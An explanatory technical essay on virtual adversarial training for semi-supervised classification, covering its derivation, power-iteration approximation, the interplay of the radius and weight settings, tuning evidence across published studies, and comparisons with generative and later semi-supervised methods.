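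The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two vectors of class probabilities p and q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. A change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), for example, gives a divergence of 0.09.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced VAT with the following definition. With $\hat\theta$ for the current parameters and f(θ, x) again for the network's class probabilities, the virtual adversarial perturbation of an input x is

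$$r_v = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat\theta, x)\,\|\,f(\hat\theta, x+r)\big).$$

Training then lowers

$$\text{labelled loss}(\theta) + \alpha \times \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat\theta, x)\,\|\,f(\theta, x+r_v)\big),$$

where the average covers labelled and unlabelled inputs alike. The labelled loss is indispensable, because a network that gives the same prediction for every input has a penalty of zero. TRADES, which came later, has a similar penalty.

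### Finding the perturbation in one step

FGSM gets its direction from the gradient of the loss at the original input. For VAT that gradient is zero because, as in TRADES, the divergence has its minimum at r = 0.

The direction has to come from the curvature instead. For small r,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat\theta, x)\,\|\,f(\hat\theta, x+r)\big) \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H r,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to r, taken at r = 0. Among perturbations of length ε, this expression is largest along u, the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. The perturbation is then εu and the divergence is ½ε²λ₁.

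For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072² ≈ 9.4 million entries, and computing its eigenvectors takes time proportional to 3,072³. Miyato and colleagues avoid this with power iteration, which multiplies a random vector d by H and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication enlarges the part of d along u relative to the rest. They do not need H itself for this, because the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance ξ along d is approximately ξHd. With one power iteration, the algorithm for an input x is as follows:

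1. Compute the prediction $f(\hat\theta, x)$ and store it.
2. Draw a random unit vector d.
3. Compute the gradient g of the divergence with respect to r at r = ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶.
4. Set $r_v = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$.
5. Compute the gradient of the divergence at x + r_v with respect to θ, and add α times this to the gradient of the labelled loss.

A logistic classifier with weights w = (3, 4) shows why one iteration can be enough. Its H is p(1 − p) times the matrix wwᵀ, where p is the predicted probability. Suppose p = 0.5 and the random vector d is (1, 0). Then Hd = (2.25, 3), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8), exactly the direction of w. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.06, 0.08) shifts the score by 0.5. The true divergence is 0.0309, and the approximation, with λ₁ = 6.25, gives 0.0313.

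The step is exact here because H has only one non-zero eigenvalue. For a network with ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, since ten probabilities that sum to one can vary in only nine independent ways. One multiplication by H therefore removes the components of d in the other 3,063 directions of a CIFAR-10 image. The result may still mix several eigenvectors, but rᵀHr is often close to its maximum. For example, if the second eigenvalue is half the first and d has equal parts along both eigenvectors, one iteration reaches 90% of the maximum.

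With K power iterations, each update needs K + 2 forward and backward passes. For K = 1 that is three, compared with two for FGSM training and eight for PGD training with seven steps. Semi-supervised training can need more compute per pass, because the penalty usually uses larger batches than the labelled loss. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues computed the labelled loss on 64 images at a time and the penalty on 256.

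### How far this is a min-max problem

If the prediction on the original input were free to change with θ, VAT would minimise the labelled loss plus α times the average of

$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\theta,x)\,\|\,f(\theta,x+r)\big).$$

This is a min-max problem, since the labelled loss does not depend on the perturbations. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) accordingly says that VAT can be straightforwardly interpreted as robust optimisation. But as in TRADES, the penalty does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a small penalty does not limit the error rate as a small worst-case loss does.

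The algorithm also departs from the min-max problem by holding the prediction on the original input fixed during each update. Suppose a network gives a class a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x + r. The full gradient would raise the 0.6 and lower the 0.9. VAT uses only the part that raises the 0.6, although the 0.9 may also change because the same parameters produce both predictions. The fixed prediction is recomputed after every update, so training does not descend one fixed function. Miyato and colleagues chose to hold the prediction fixed in 2015 because it gave better results on test data.

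The other departure is that VAT treats the perturbation as a constant when it computes the parameter step, even though the perturbation depends on θ. By Danskin's theorem, this would be correct if the perturbation were the unique exact maximiser. In practice the perturbation is approximate, so some error remains. When Miyato and colleagues tried to include the perturbation's derivative, it fluctuated strongly and the penalty no longer regularised the network effectively.

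At larger radii, VAT can also step in the wrong direction, because its quadratic approximation is the same for u and −u and the random vector d decides which of the two the algorithm returns. Suppose a logistic classifier with weights of length 5 gives an input a probability of 99.3%, and ε = 1. A step towards the boundary lowers the probability to 50%, a divergence of 0.65. A step the other way raises it to nearly 100%, a divergence of only 0.03. An exact search would always step towards the boundary, whereas VAT does so about half the time.

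### Why ε and α overlap

Substituting ½ε²λ₁ for the largest divergence turns the objective into

$$\text{labelled loss} + \tfrac12\,\alpha\,\epsilon^2 \times \text{average of } \lambda_1(x,\theta).$$

The two settings appear only in the product αε², the counterpart of λε² in TRADES. Training with ε = 2 and α = 1 should therefore act like training with ε = 1 and α = 4.

Holding the original prediction fixed does not change this for small ε, at least in ReLU networks. It adds a term to the gradient that has opposite signs for u and −u, so the term averages to zero over the random starts.

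In linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the equivalence is exact at every radius. Miyato and colleagues show that the largest divergence is ε²‖w‖₂²/(2σ²), which has the form of a ridge penalty. The same form follows from the worst-case squared error of ordinary adversarial training, (|r| + ε‖w‖₂)², where r is the residual. VAT uses the model's own prediction as the target, so r is zero and only ε²‖w‖₂² remains. This removes the term containing |r|, which made the fitted slope flat and then suddenly steep as ε grew.

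For classifiers, the equivalence fails once ε is large enough to make the quadratic approximation inaccurate. The table lists α times the exact largest divergence for a logistic classifier.

| Probability at x | Length of w | ε = 2, α = 1 | ε = 1, α = 4 | ½αε²λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 5 | 4.31 | 7.25 | 12.5 |
| 99.3% | 5 | 4.93 | 2.61 | 0.33 |

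The two pairs of settings give nearly the same penalty when the weight vector is short. When it is long, the pair with the larger α penalises uncertain inputs more, and the pair with the larger ε penalises confident ones more. This matters for training because a large radius penalises confident predictions that a small radius hardly penalises.

### The advice to fix α

Miyato and colleagues tested both settings in 2017 on MNIST with all the labels. They varied ε with α fixed at 1, then varied α with ε fixed at 1, 2 and 3. The best validation results came with α = 1 and ε = 2. They then kept α at 1 for all their benchmark results and tuned only ε. They advise users to prioritise ε, but add that at large radii the two settings can no longer be combined into one, and finding the best pair requires a search.

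The advice is sensible for a limited tuning budget. At small radii, tuning ε alone can produce any penalty strength, and at larger radii ε also determines which inputs the penalty reaches. The evidence for α = 1 is thinner. It consists of one sweep on fully labelled MNIST and good results elsewhere, which show that α = 1 can work but not that another value would do worse. There is no reported sweep of α on CIFAR-10, where the best radius distorts images heavily and the small-ε argument is least reliable.

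### How much the best radius varies

For semi-supervised MNIST, the 2015 paper chose ε from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when there were 100 labels, and from 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 when there were 600, 1,000 or 3,000. Between the middle values of these ranges, ε² increases by a factor of about 44, so with α fixed at 1 the penalty became much heavier as labels were added. These are the values Miyato and colleagues searched, so they reflect prior expectations or earlier trials as well as the final choice. A plausible reason for the smaller radii is that 100 labels give only a weak training signal, which a heavy penalty can overwhelm.

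In other problems, the best radius may depend less on the number of labels. In *Adversarial Feature Distribution Alignment for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Mayer, Paul and Timofte (2019) kept α at 1 and found that the same radius worked best at every number of labels they tested. It was ε = 3.5 on SVHN, with 150 to 1,000 labels, and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, with 250 to 4,000. But their validation sets were no larger than their labelled training sets. With 150 validation images and an error near 18%, the standard error of one measurement is about three percentage points, so they could easily have missed a better radius with the fewest labels.

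The radii for SVHN and CIFAR-10 are measured on different scales, so the fact that the CIFAR-10 radius is more than twice as large doesn't mean that CIFAR-10 tolerates larger perturbations. Mayer and colleagues scaled SVHN pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves distances the same as on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 perturbation of 3.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, then changes each value by 0.063, or 16 brightness steps. They ZCA-whitened CIFAR-10, which rescales the data so that it varies about equally in every direction. If the original images have a standard deviation of 5 along one direction and 0.05 along another, one unit of whitened distance corresponds to 5 in the first and 0.05 in the second. A ball in whitened space is therefore a stretched ellipsoid in pixel space, and no single pixel radius matches it.

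Radii also need careful comparison within one data set. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues reduced SVHN images to 768 values, whitened them and searched radii from 1 to 5. Those radii can hardly be compared with the 3.5 of Mayer and colleagues. The number of input values matters too. If MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, a radius of 2 spread evenly changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.071. The larger SVHN radius of 3.5 changes each value by slightly less, 0.063.

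Looking at the perturbed images is a way to judge the radius without relying on its units. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues showed virtual adversarial examples made with several radii. At small radii, people could hardly tell them from the originals. At the radius with the best validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, the images were "on the verge of total corruption". Still larger radii made the network too smooth and raised its error. A developer who chose ε to keep perturbations invisible would therefore probably set it too low.

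In another CIFAR-10 test in the same paper, images were nearly unidentifiable at a radius of around 1. That is hard to reconcile with the radius of 8 that Mayer and colleagues attribute to this paper, unless the two figures use different scales.

Oliver and colleagues provide separate evidence on the need for tuning. They implemented VAT and several other methods on the same network and gave each method, including ordinary training on the labelled images alone, 1,000 trials of automatic tuning. They then simplified the tuned settings and shared them between methods wherever this did little harm. The learning rate, the weight of the consistency penalty and VAT's ε were among the few settings that still differed. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, VAT had an error of 13.86%, compared with 20.26% for ordinary training. VAT therefore still did better when both methods were well tuned, though this result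 followed a far larger search than a sweep of one radius.

### Random perturbations and extra iterations

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the direction of the perturbation matters by comparing VAT with random perturbation training. This uses the same penalty but skips the power iteration, so the perturbation is a random vector of length ε. The table gives test errors for matching networks.

| Data set | Labels | Random perturbation | VAT |
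|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |

VAT had the lower error in every row. The gap on MNIST with 100 labels is far larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.30 and 0.03 points). With 1,000 labels, the gap of 0.31 points is smaller than the random method's standard deviation of 0.54 points. Random perturbations also help. In the 2015 experiments, a different network trained on 100 labels without either penalty had an error of 21.98%.

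High dimension explains much of the difference. The average of rᵀHr over random directions is ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of input values. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels and at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, this is at most 1.1% of the value in the worst direction. To second order, a random perturbation must therefore be at least nine times as long to produce the same penalty. The search ranges in the 2015 paper differ by a factor of this order, at 5 to 15 for random perturbations and 1 to 3 for VAT on fully labelled MNIST.

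Random directions also make the gradient noisier. On MNIST, its relative standard deviation was up to three times that of VAT. Miyato and colleagues tried to remove this disadvantage by averaging nine random perturbations per update and using the best α, which was 7. VAT with α = 1 still did better, so noise doesn't fully explain the difference. But they fixed ε at 2 for both methods, and at that radius, to second order, even α = 7 gives the random method at most about 8% of VAT's penalty. The main comparison is fairer in this respect because the random method could use radii up to 50 on fully labelled MNIST, and VAT still had the lower error.

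More power iterations did not reduce the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, which was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that λ₁ was much larger than the second eigenvalue, and warn that this may not hold for other networks and data. But extra iterations only improve the estimate of u, which describes the curvature at the original input. They do not search the ball at a distance of ε, where the quadratic approximation may be poor, so the result does not show whether a PGD-style search for the largest divergence would help.

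### The version for text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied both adversarial training and VAT to text by perturbing word embeddings, with the aim of improving accuracy on ordinary text. They do not present this as a defence, since a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot modify the embeddings directly.

A network that learns its own embeddings could escape the penalty by making them very large. To prevent this, "Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" normalises each coordinate to mean zero and variance one over the training text, weighting each word by its frequency. This also gives ε a fixed scale. However, ε limits the perturbation to the whole sequence of embeddings, so a text a quarter as long receives perturbations twice as large per word.

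They first chose the architecture, batch size and number of training steps for the baseline. For each method they then tuned ε and the rate of dropout on the embeddings, using a validation set. The baseline used dropout too, so ε is the only setting that the adversarial methods add. The penalty had a weight of 1 throughout. The table gives test errors on two collections of film reviews.

| Training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
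|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% | 17.9% |
| Random perturbation, labelled only | 7.20% | – |
| Random perturbation, labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 16.8% |
| VAT | 5.91% | 19.1% |
| Adversarial and VAT together | 6.09% | 16.6% |

VAT did best on IMDB, which has 25,000 labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. A radius of 5 worked very well for both adversarial training and VAT, although their best radii differed. Random perturbations again helped less than adversarial ones.

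On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT alone did worse than the baseline. The labelled set consists of about 9,600 snippets averaging 20 words, and the unlabelled text came from nearly eight million Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the labelled loss, so the network learned to make stable predictions instead of correct ones. But a small enough ε makes the penalty negligible, so a search that included such radii and measured the error accurately should have done about as well as the baseline. Either the search did not include small enough radii, or the validation error was too noisy to show that they worked better. Miyato and colleagues did not try a smaller α, which would have reduced the weight of the unlabelled reviews without shrinking the neighbourhood.

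## Is it easier to tune than semi-supervised generative methods?

When Miyato and colleagues introduced VAT in 2015, they listed having at most two settings among its advantages. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues compared VAT on this point with generative methods, which learn a model of the inputs as well as a classifier. VAT has two scalar settings, and they had needed to tune only ε. They argued that for many methods that learn the joint distribution p(x, y), the bottleneck in training is choosing settings for the generative part, p(x) or p(x | y), and that such methods usually take considerable expertise to implement.

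The VAT paper reports no experiment that measures the effort needed to tune each method. The researchers tuned VAT themselves and copied the generative methods' error rates from the original papers. Those figures don't show how many settings each group tried before it reached its published result.

### What a generative method has to set

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder maps an input to a probability distribution over a short list of hidden numbers, the latent variables, and the decoder maps latent variables back to an input. In the semi-supervised version that Kingma and colleagues published in 2014, the decoder also receives the class, so the latent variables need to describe only the rest of the image, such as the slant of the handwriting. Training on a labelled image raises a lower bound B(x, y) on the log-probability of the image and its label. For an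 unlabelled image, a classifier q supplies a probability for each class, and training raises

$$\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,B(x,y) + H\big(q(y\mid x)\big),$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the classifier is. The classifier learns from unlabelled images because this sum is larger when it favours the class under which the decoder explains the image best.

Kingma and colleagues added the ordinary labelled loss to their objective and set its weight by one rule throughout. Their other choices concerned the networks, where they used 50 latent variables and hidden layers of 500 or 600 units. Their best version stacks two models, the first trained on images alone and the second on the first one's latent variables. With 100 MNIST labels, the second model alone had an error of about 12%, compared with 3.33% for the stack. Stacking the models therefore mattered far more here than fine-tuning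 a number would have.

Ladder networks (Rasmus et al., 2015) are a borderline case, since Miyato and colleagues discuss them both among noise-based methods and among generative models. A ladder network processes each input twice, once clean and once with noise added at every layer, and a decoder tries to reconstruct each layer's clean values from the noisy ones. The settings are the noise level and a weight for each layer's reconstruction error. On MNIST the weights were 1,000 for the input, 10 for the first hidden layer and 0.1 for each of the others. Trying three values for each of the seven weights and the noise level would take 3⁸ = 6,561 runs, and Rasmus and colleagues acknowledged that they had explored this space only sparsely.

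In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Salimans and colleagues adapted this to semi-supervised learning in 2016 by making the classifier the discriminator and giving it one extra class for generated images. An unlabelled image is real, so the classifier should assign it to one of the ordinary classes, whichever that is. In their feature-matching version, the generator minimises

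$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_x\, h(x) - \mathbb{E}_z\, h(G(z))\,\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where h(x) is the output of a hidden layer of the classifier and G(z) is the image generated from the random numbers z. The generator thus tries to match the average features of real images. Each network's task changes as the other one learns, so a learning rate that suits one may spoil the other. The generator's objective is a further choice. Feature matching worked well for classification, whereas minibatch discrimination, an alternative that produced better-looking images, did not work for it at all.

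| Method | Extra networks | Scalar settings in the objective | Main other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Encoder and decoder | Weight of the labelled loss | Latent variables, size of each network, stacking |
| Ladder network | Decoder | Noise level, one weight per layer | Form of the decoder |
| GAN with feature matching | Generator | Weight of the unlabelled loss | Size of the generator, layer to match, noise in the classifier, balance of learning rates |
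| VAT | None | ε and α | Number of power iterations, step ξ |

The autoencoder and the GAN have fewer scalars to set in their objectives than VAT does. The case that VAT is easier to tune rests on the last column, and on VAT adding no network whose size and training we would have to choose.

### The error rates of 2017

The table gives the test errors that Miyato and colleagues compared in 2017. The two auxiliary models are later models related to the variational autoencoder, and CatGAN is another adversarial method.

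| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, stacked | 3.33% | – | – |
| Skip deep generative model | 1.32% | 16.61% | – |
| Auxiliary deep generative model | 0.96% | 22.86% | – |
| Ladder network | 1.06% | – | 20.40% |
| CatGAN | 1.91% | – | 19.58% |
| GAN with feature matching | 0.93% | 8.11% | 18.63% |
| VAT | 1.36% | 6.83% | 14.87% |

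Even if VAT is easier to tune, it did not always have a lower error than the generative methods. On MNIST, the feature-matching GAN misclassified about 93 of the 10,000 test digits and VAT about 136. Three other methods in the table also did better than VAT on MNIST. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, VAT had the lowest error in the table. On both, Miyato and colleagues used a classifier with practically the same structure as the one in the GAN experiments, so the choice of network does not explain VAT's advantage over the GAN.

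The spread between runs may be better evidence about tuning than the averages are. On CIFAR-10 the GAN's error had a standard deviation of 2.32 points, compared with 0.13 for VAT. For a one-point difference between two settings to be twice the standard error of the comparison, a developer would need about 43 runs of each setting with the GAN, but only one of each with VAT. The VAT figure comes from only three runs, so the true ratio is uncertain, but the gap is wide enough that comparing settings likely took fewer runs for VAT. The spread on SVHN was also larger for the GAN (1.3 points against 0.24). VAT's lead in average error there was 1.28 points, about one standard deviation of the GAN's results, which weakens that comparison.

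Generative methods soon caught up. Later in 2017, Dai and colleagues argued in *Good Semi-Supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* that a generator helps a classifier most when it produces images from the gaps between classes, instead of realistic ones. With a generator built for this purpose, they reached error rates of about 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and 4.3% on SVHN. Tuning the generator therefore involves more than modelling p(x) accurately, since the most accurate model need not give the best classifier. Their method also had more to tune, including a term that keeps the generated images varied.

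### Does a count of settings measure difficulty?

How easy a method is to tune depends less on the number of settings than on how much of each setting's range works. Suppose one method has a single setting that gives good results over 5% of the range a developer would search. Ten random trials then have a 40% chance of finding a good value. If another method has three settings, each of which works over half of its range regardless of the others, one combination in eight is good. Ten trials then have a 74% chance of finding a good combination, so the method with three settings is easier to tune.

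Counting settings is a limited way to judge how easy a method is to tune. The two-point regression is an extreme case, since ε was its only setting, yet nearly every radius gave a slope of either 1 or 0. The simplified ladder network that Rasmus and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reconstructs only the top layer, so it has one noise level and one weight. It has as many settings as VAT, yet its error was 20.40%.

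In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues measured how tuning affects GANs. They gave seven kinds of GAN the same hyperparameter search budgets on several data sets and scored the generated images by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images. Most of the models reached similar scores once the search was long enough, and which one seemed best depended on the budget and the data set. A published ranking of GANs may therefore reflect how long each group spent tuning.

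The study supports the view that GANs need a lot of tuning, but it concerns image quality. Someone training a semi-supervised GAN can watch the classification error on validation data, as a user of VAT does. The lesson about budgets also applies to VAT. If a method's reported error depends on the length of the search, readers cannot tell from the 2017 table whether a method has a lower error because it is better or because its search was longer.

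### What VAT needs in practice

The count of two hyperparameters leaves out several choices that Miyato and colleagues made in 2017. For semi-supervised MNIST, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the hidden units because it stabilised training. They used different batch sizes for the labelled loss and the penalty, and halved both sizes for SVHN and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the networks did not seem to converge in 48,000 updates, so they trained for 200,000. They also chose a new ε for every data set.

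Miyato and colleagues got their lowest errors by adding an entropy minimisation term to the loss. The term is the average entropy of the network's predictions, and it pushes the network towards confident answers on unlabelled images. In a larger network, it reduced VAT's error from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN and from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10. Miyato and colleagues set the term's weight to 1, but the weight is a third scalar that one could tune.

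Oliver and colleagues did tune it. After their 1,000 trials per method, they settled on these values for VAT:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.003 |
| Weight of the penalty (α) | 0.3 |
| Radius (ε) | 6 on CIFAR-10, 1 on SVHN |
| Step for the power iteration (ξ) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Weight of the entropy term | 0.06 |

They also raised the weight of the penalty gradually from zero over the first 200,000 updates. Even in this careful search, ε was the only value they had to change between the two data sets, which they attribute to the different scaling of the inputs. This supports part of the original claim, since the other settings carried over. But their best configuration used an α of 0.3, contrary to the advice to keep it at 1.

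Different groups have used very different settings on SVHN. Oliver and colleagues scaled pixels to between −1 and 1, so their radius of 1 equals 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they used α = 0.3. Mayer and colleagues used a radius of 3.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, with α = 1. To second order, the strength of the penalty is proportional to αε², which is 0.075 for Oliver and colleagues and 12.25 for Mayer and colleagues, a ratio of about 160. Yet their errors with 1,000 labels were similar, at 5.63% and 5.91% respectively.

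One explanation is that VAT works over a very wide range of strengths, which would make it easy to tune. Another is that the best strength depends heavily on the network and training schedule, which differed between the two groups. In that case, a developer with a new network would have to search again. The approximation also breaks down at large radii, so the true ratio of the penalties may be much smaller than 160. A sweep of ε on both networks would show which explanation is right.

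Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Class Classification without Multi-Class Labels*, tested VAT without tuning it, arguing that a fair comparison gives every method the same tuning budget and that hyperparameter search is often impractical with few labels. They set the weights of the labelled and unlabelled terms from the amounts of data. With 4,000 labels among 50,000 images, this gives the unlabelled term 12.5 times the weight of the labelled one, whereas Miyato and colleagues had weighted them equally. They kept ε at the value from the original VAT paper.

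VAT performed well with a borrowed ε. Hsu and colleagues describe their own method, which reached an error of 18.0% on CIFAR-10, as on a par with VAT, and report that the methods ranked in the same order as in the study by Oliver and colleagues. VAT's tuning budget was not quite zero, because somebody had used labels to find the borrowed ε. But that value probably did not fit exactly. The original experiments whitened the images, while Hsu and colleagues only normalised them, so the same ε describes a ball of a different shape. Their own method has no settings of this kind, so counting settings alone would rank it above VAT.

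### Tuning with few labels

Semi-supervised learning is meant for cases with few labels, but most of the published tuning used many. For the MNIST result with 100 training labels, Miyato and colleagues chose ε on a validation set of 1,000 labelled digits. Rasmus and colleagues used 10,000 for the ladder network. Oliver and colleagues point out that the standard SVHN validation set has about 7,000 labels and that anyone who had them would train on them. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues were stricter and took the 1,000 validation images from the 4,000 labelled ones.

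Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how small a difference in error a validation set can detect. The inequality bounds the chance that an average of n independent outcomes is far from its true value. By this bound, a measured error is within one percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence if the validation set has nearly 20,000 examples. This figure is pessimistic because the bound allows for any error rate. For an error near 14%, the usual normal approximation gives about 4,600, which is still more than all the labels in the standard semi-supervised CIFAR-10 benchmark. Many of the differences between the methods they compared were around one point or less.

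They then checked this on trained networks. They measured the validation error of SVHN models trained on 1,000 labels, using ten separate samples of various sizes. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation images, but not with 100, a more realistic number, even when they compared the methods on the same images.

A long search makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 settings all have a true error of 14%, and their mistakes on 100 validation images are independent. The luckiest setting will typically show an error of about 4%, while the luckiest of ten would show about 9%. Real settings share many of their mistakes, so the effect of luck is smaller in practice, but a search over many settings still has more chances to pick one that did well by luck. This is the best argument for a method with one important setting. The sweep is short, and 100 images are enough to rule out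 very bad values, since an error of 40% is easy to tell from one of 14%.

Mayer and colleagues came closest to realistic conditions because they used small validation sets. For every method and every number of labels, they also tuned the learning rate over a few values and the number of labelled images per batch over five. They found that the best number per batch depended on how many labels there were, so VAT had at least one more setting to tune. The table compares VAT with two other methods that penalise unstable predictions. The Π-model compares two predictions for randomly altered copies of an image, and Mean Teacher takes its targets from a running average of the network's past parameters.

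| Training | SVHN, 150 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 36.81% | 10.74% | 54.69% | 19.74% |
| Π-model | 31.23% | 6.12% | 53.68% | 15.98% |
| Mean Teacher | 29.69% | 5.03% | 53.09% | 15.35% |
| VAT | 18.30% | 5.91% | 39.90% | 12.59% |

With the fewest labels, VAT gained much more than the other two methods, even though the validation sets were tiny. Its results also varied widely at that label count, with a standard deviation of about four points on both data sets. The comparison may overstate VAT's advantage, because the other methods seem to have done worse than they could. With 250 SVHN labels, Mean Teacher had an error of 11.85% in these experiments, while the paper that introduced it reported 4.35%. The smaller validation sets may account for part of this gap, and differences in implementation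 for the rest.

A developer may be able to avoid the tuning problem by first training on another labelled data set. Oliver and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for VAT with entropy minimisation, even though they had not tuned any settings for this purpose. When they removed the ImageNet classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10, the error was 12.91%. The same approach failed on SVHN, so it depends on having a large labelled data set that is close enough to the task.

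### No comparison with equal budgets

No published study seems to have given VAT and a generative method the same tuning budget. Oliver and colleagues used equal budgets but considered only methods that add a term to the loss without otherwise changing the network or its training. Lucic and colleagues used equal budgets for generative models but did not test classification. Hsu and colleagues and Mayer and colleagues each compared VAT with other methods fairly evenly, but none of those methods learns a model of the inputs.

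Oliver and colleagues say they preferred methods that were simple to describe and implement, and that were then the most accurate on image benchmarks. This is weak evidence for the claim. Two of the group, Odena and Goodfellow, had worked on GANs, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation for the choice. But their preference is a judgement about convenience, and it does not show how many trials either kind of method needs.

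A direct test would train the same classifier with VAT and with a generative method, drawing each method's settings at random from ranges fixed in advance. After each trial, it would select the setting with the best validation error so far and plot its test error against the number of trials. VAT would be easier to tune if its curve levelled off sooner, even if the generative method ended with a lower error. I would expect VAT's curve to level off sooner than those of the GANs of 2016, because their results varied between runs and they have an extra network. I am much less sure about a variational autoencoder with a fixed architecture.

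### Later methods

VAT was among the best semi-supervised methods in 2018, but others soon overtook it. Berthelot and colleagues introduced MixMatch in 2019. It averages the network's predictions over several altered copies of an image and trains on blends of images. In their tests with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, MixMatch had an error of about 11%, compared with 36% for VAT. With 4,000 labels, the errors were about 6% for MixMatch and 11% for VAT. A year later, Sohn and colleagues introduced FixMatch, which had an error of about 5% with 250 labels. FixMatch takes the network's prediction for a mildly altered image and, if the prediction is confident enough, trains the network to predict the same class for a heavily altered copy.

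FixMatch also competes with VAT on ease of tuning, since Sohn and colleagues kept nearly all its settings the same across data sets. But much of the work is now in choosing alterations, such as rotations and changes of colour, and these choices draw on years of experience with photographs. FixMatch also assumes that the alterations leave the label unchanged, as Miyato and colleagues noted of earlier methods of this kind. VAT needs no list of safe alterations, so it may still be useful for data where nobody has one, such as sensor readings.

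The most recent generative methods use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. In dual pseudo training (2023), a semi-supervised classifier first labels all the images. A diffusion model then learns to generate images of each class from these labels, and the classifier trains again on both real and generated images. With one to five ImageNet labels per class, the method raised accuracy by two to three points over the classifier alone.

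Such a method needs all the classifier's settings, plus a diffusion network, a noise schedule, a number of sampling steps, a guidance strength (how strongly the class steers the image) and a number of generated images per class. This is more than VAT requires. However, diffusion models are easier to train than GANs because the network learns to predict the noise by ordinary regression, rather than training against a second network that is also changing. Developers can also start from published networks and settings, which removes much of the tuning.

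### Generated images in adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues regarded VAT and generative methods as complementary and suggested combining them. Tangent-normal adversarial regularisation, a method from 2019, combines them by using a generative model to estimate the surface on which natural images lie. It then separately penalises changes in the prediction along that surface and away from it. This is related to the tangent-plane set that Shaham and colleagues had considered. With a variational autoencoder as the generative model, Mayer and colleagues list the method's errors as 3.74% on SVHN and 8.85% on CIFAR-10. VAT with entropy minimisation has errors of 3.86% and 10.55%. The gain on CIFAR-10 is clear, but the developer has to set up an autoencoder and choose the sizes of two kinds of perturbation.

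A simpler combination has become common in adversarial training with labels. The developer trains a generative model on the training images, generates many more and adds them to the training set. This addresses the shortage of data that makes robust accuracy fall on new inputs. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues used this method to reach a robust accuracy of about 66% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues reached about 71% with a better diffusion model and up to 50 million generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also used generated images to train their still more robust networks.

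Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with TRADES. Its stability term, like the penalty in VAT, needs no label, but its accuracy term does. If the generator produces images of a requested class, that class is the label. Otherwise an ordinary classifier can label the images. These results do not carry over directly to semi-supervised learning, because a generator that learned the classes from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels does not help someone who has only 4,000.

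This arrangement removes much of the bottleneck that Miyato and colleagues described. In a semi-supervised GAN, the generator and classifier learn together, so changing one can require new settings for the other. Here, one group tunes the generator once, and others can reuse its images. The classifier's developer chooses how many images to use and what share of each batch they fill. The images don't depend on ε, so the developer can sweep the training radius without retraining the generator.
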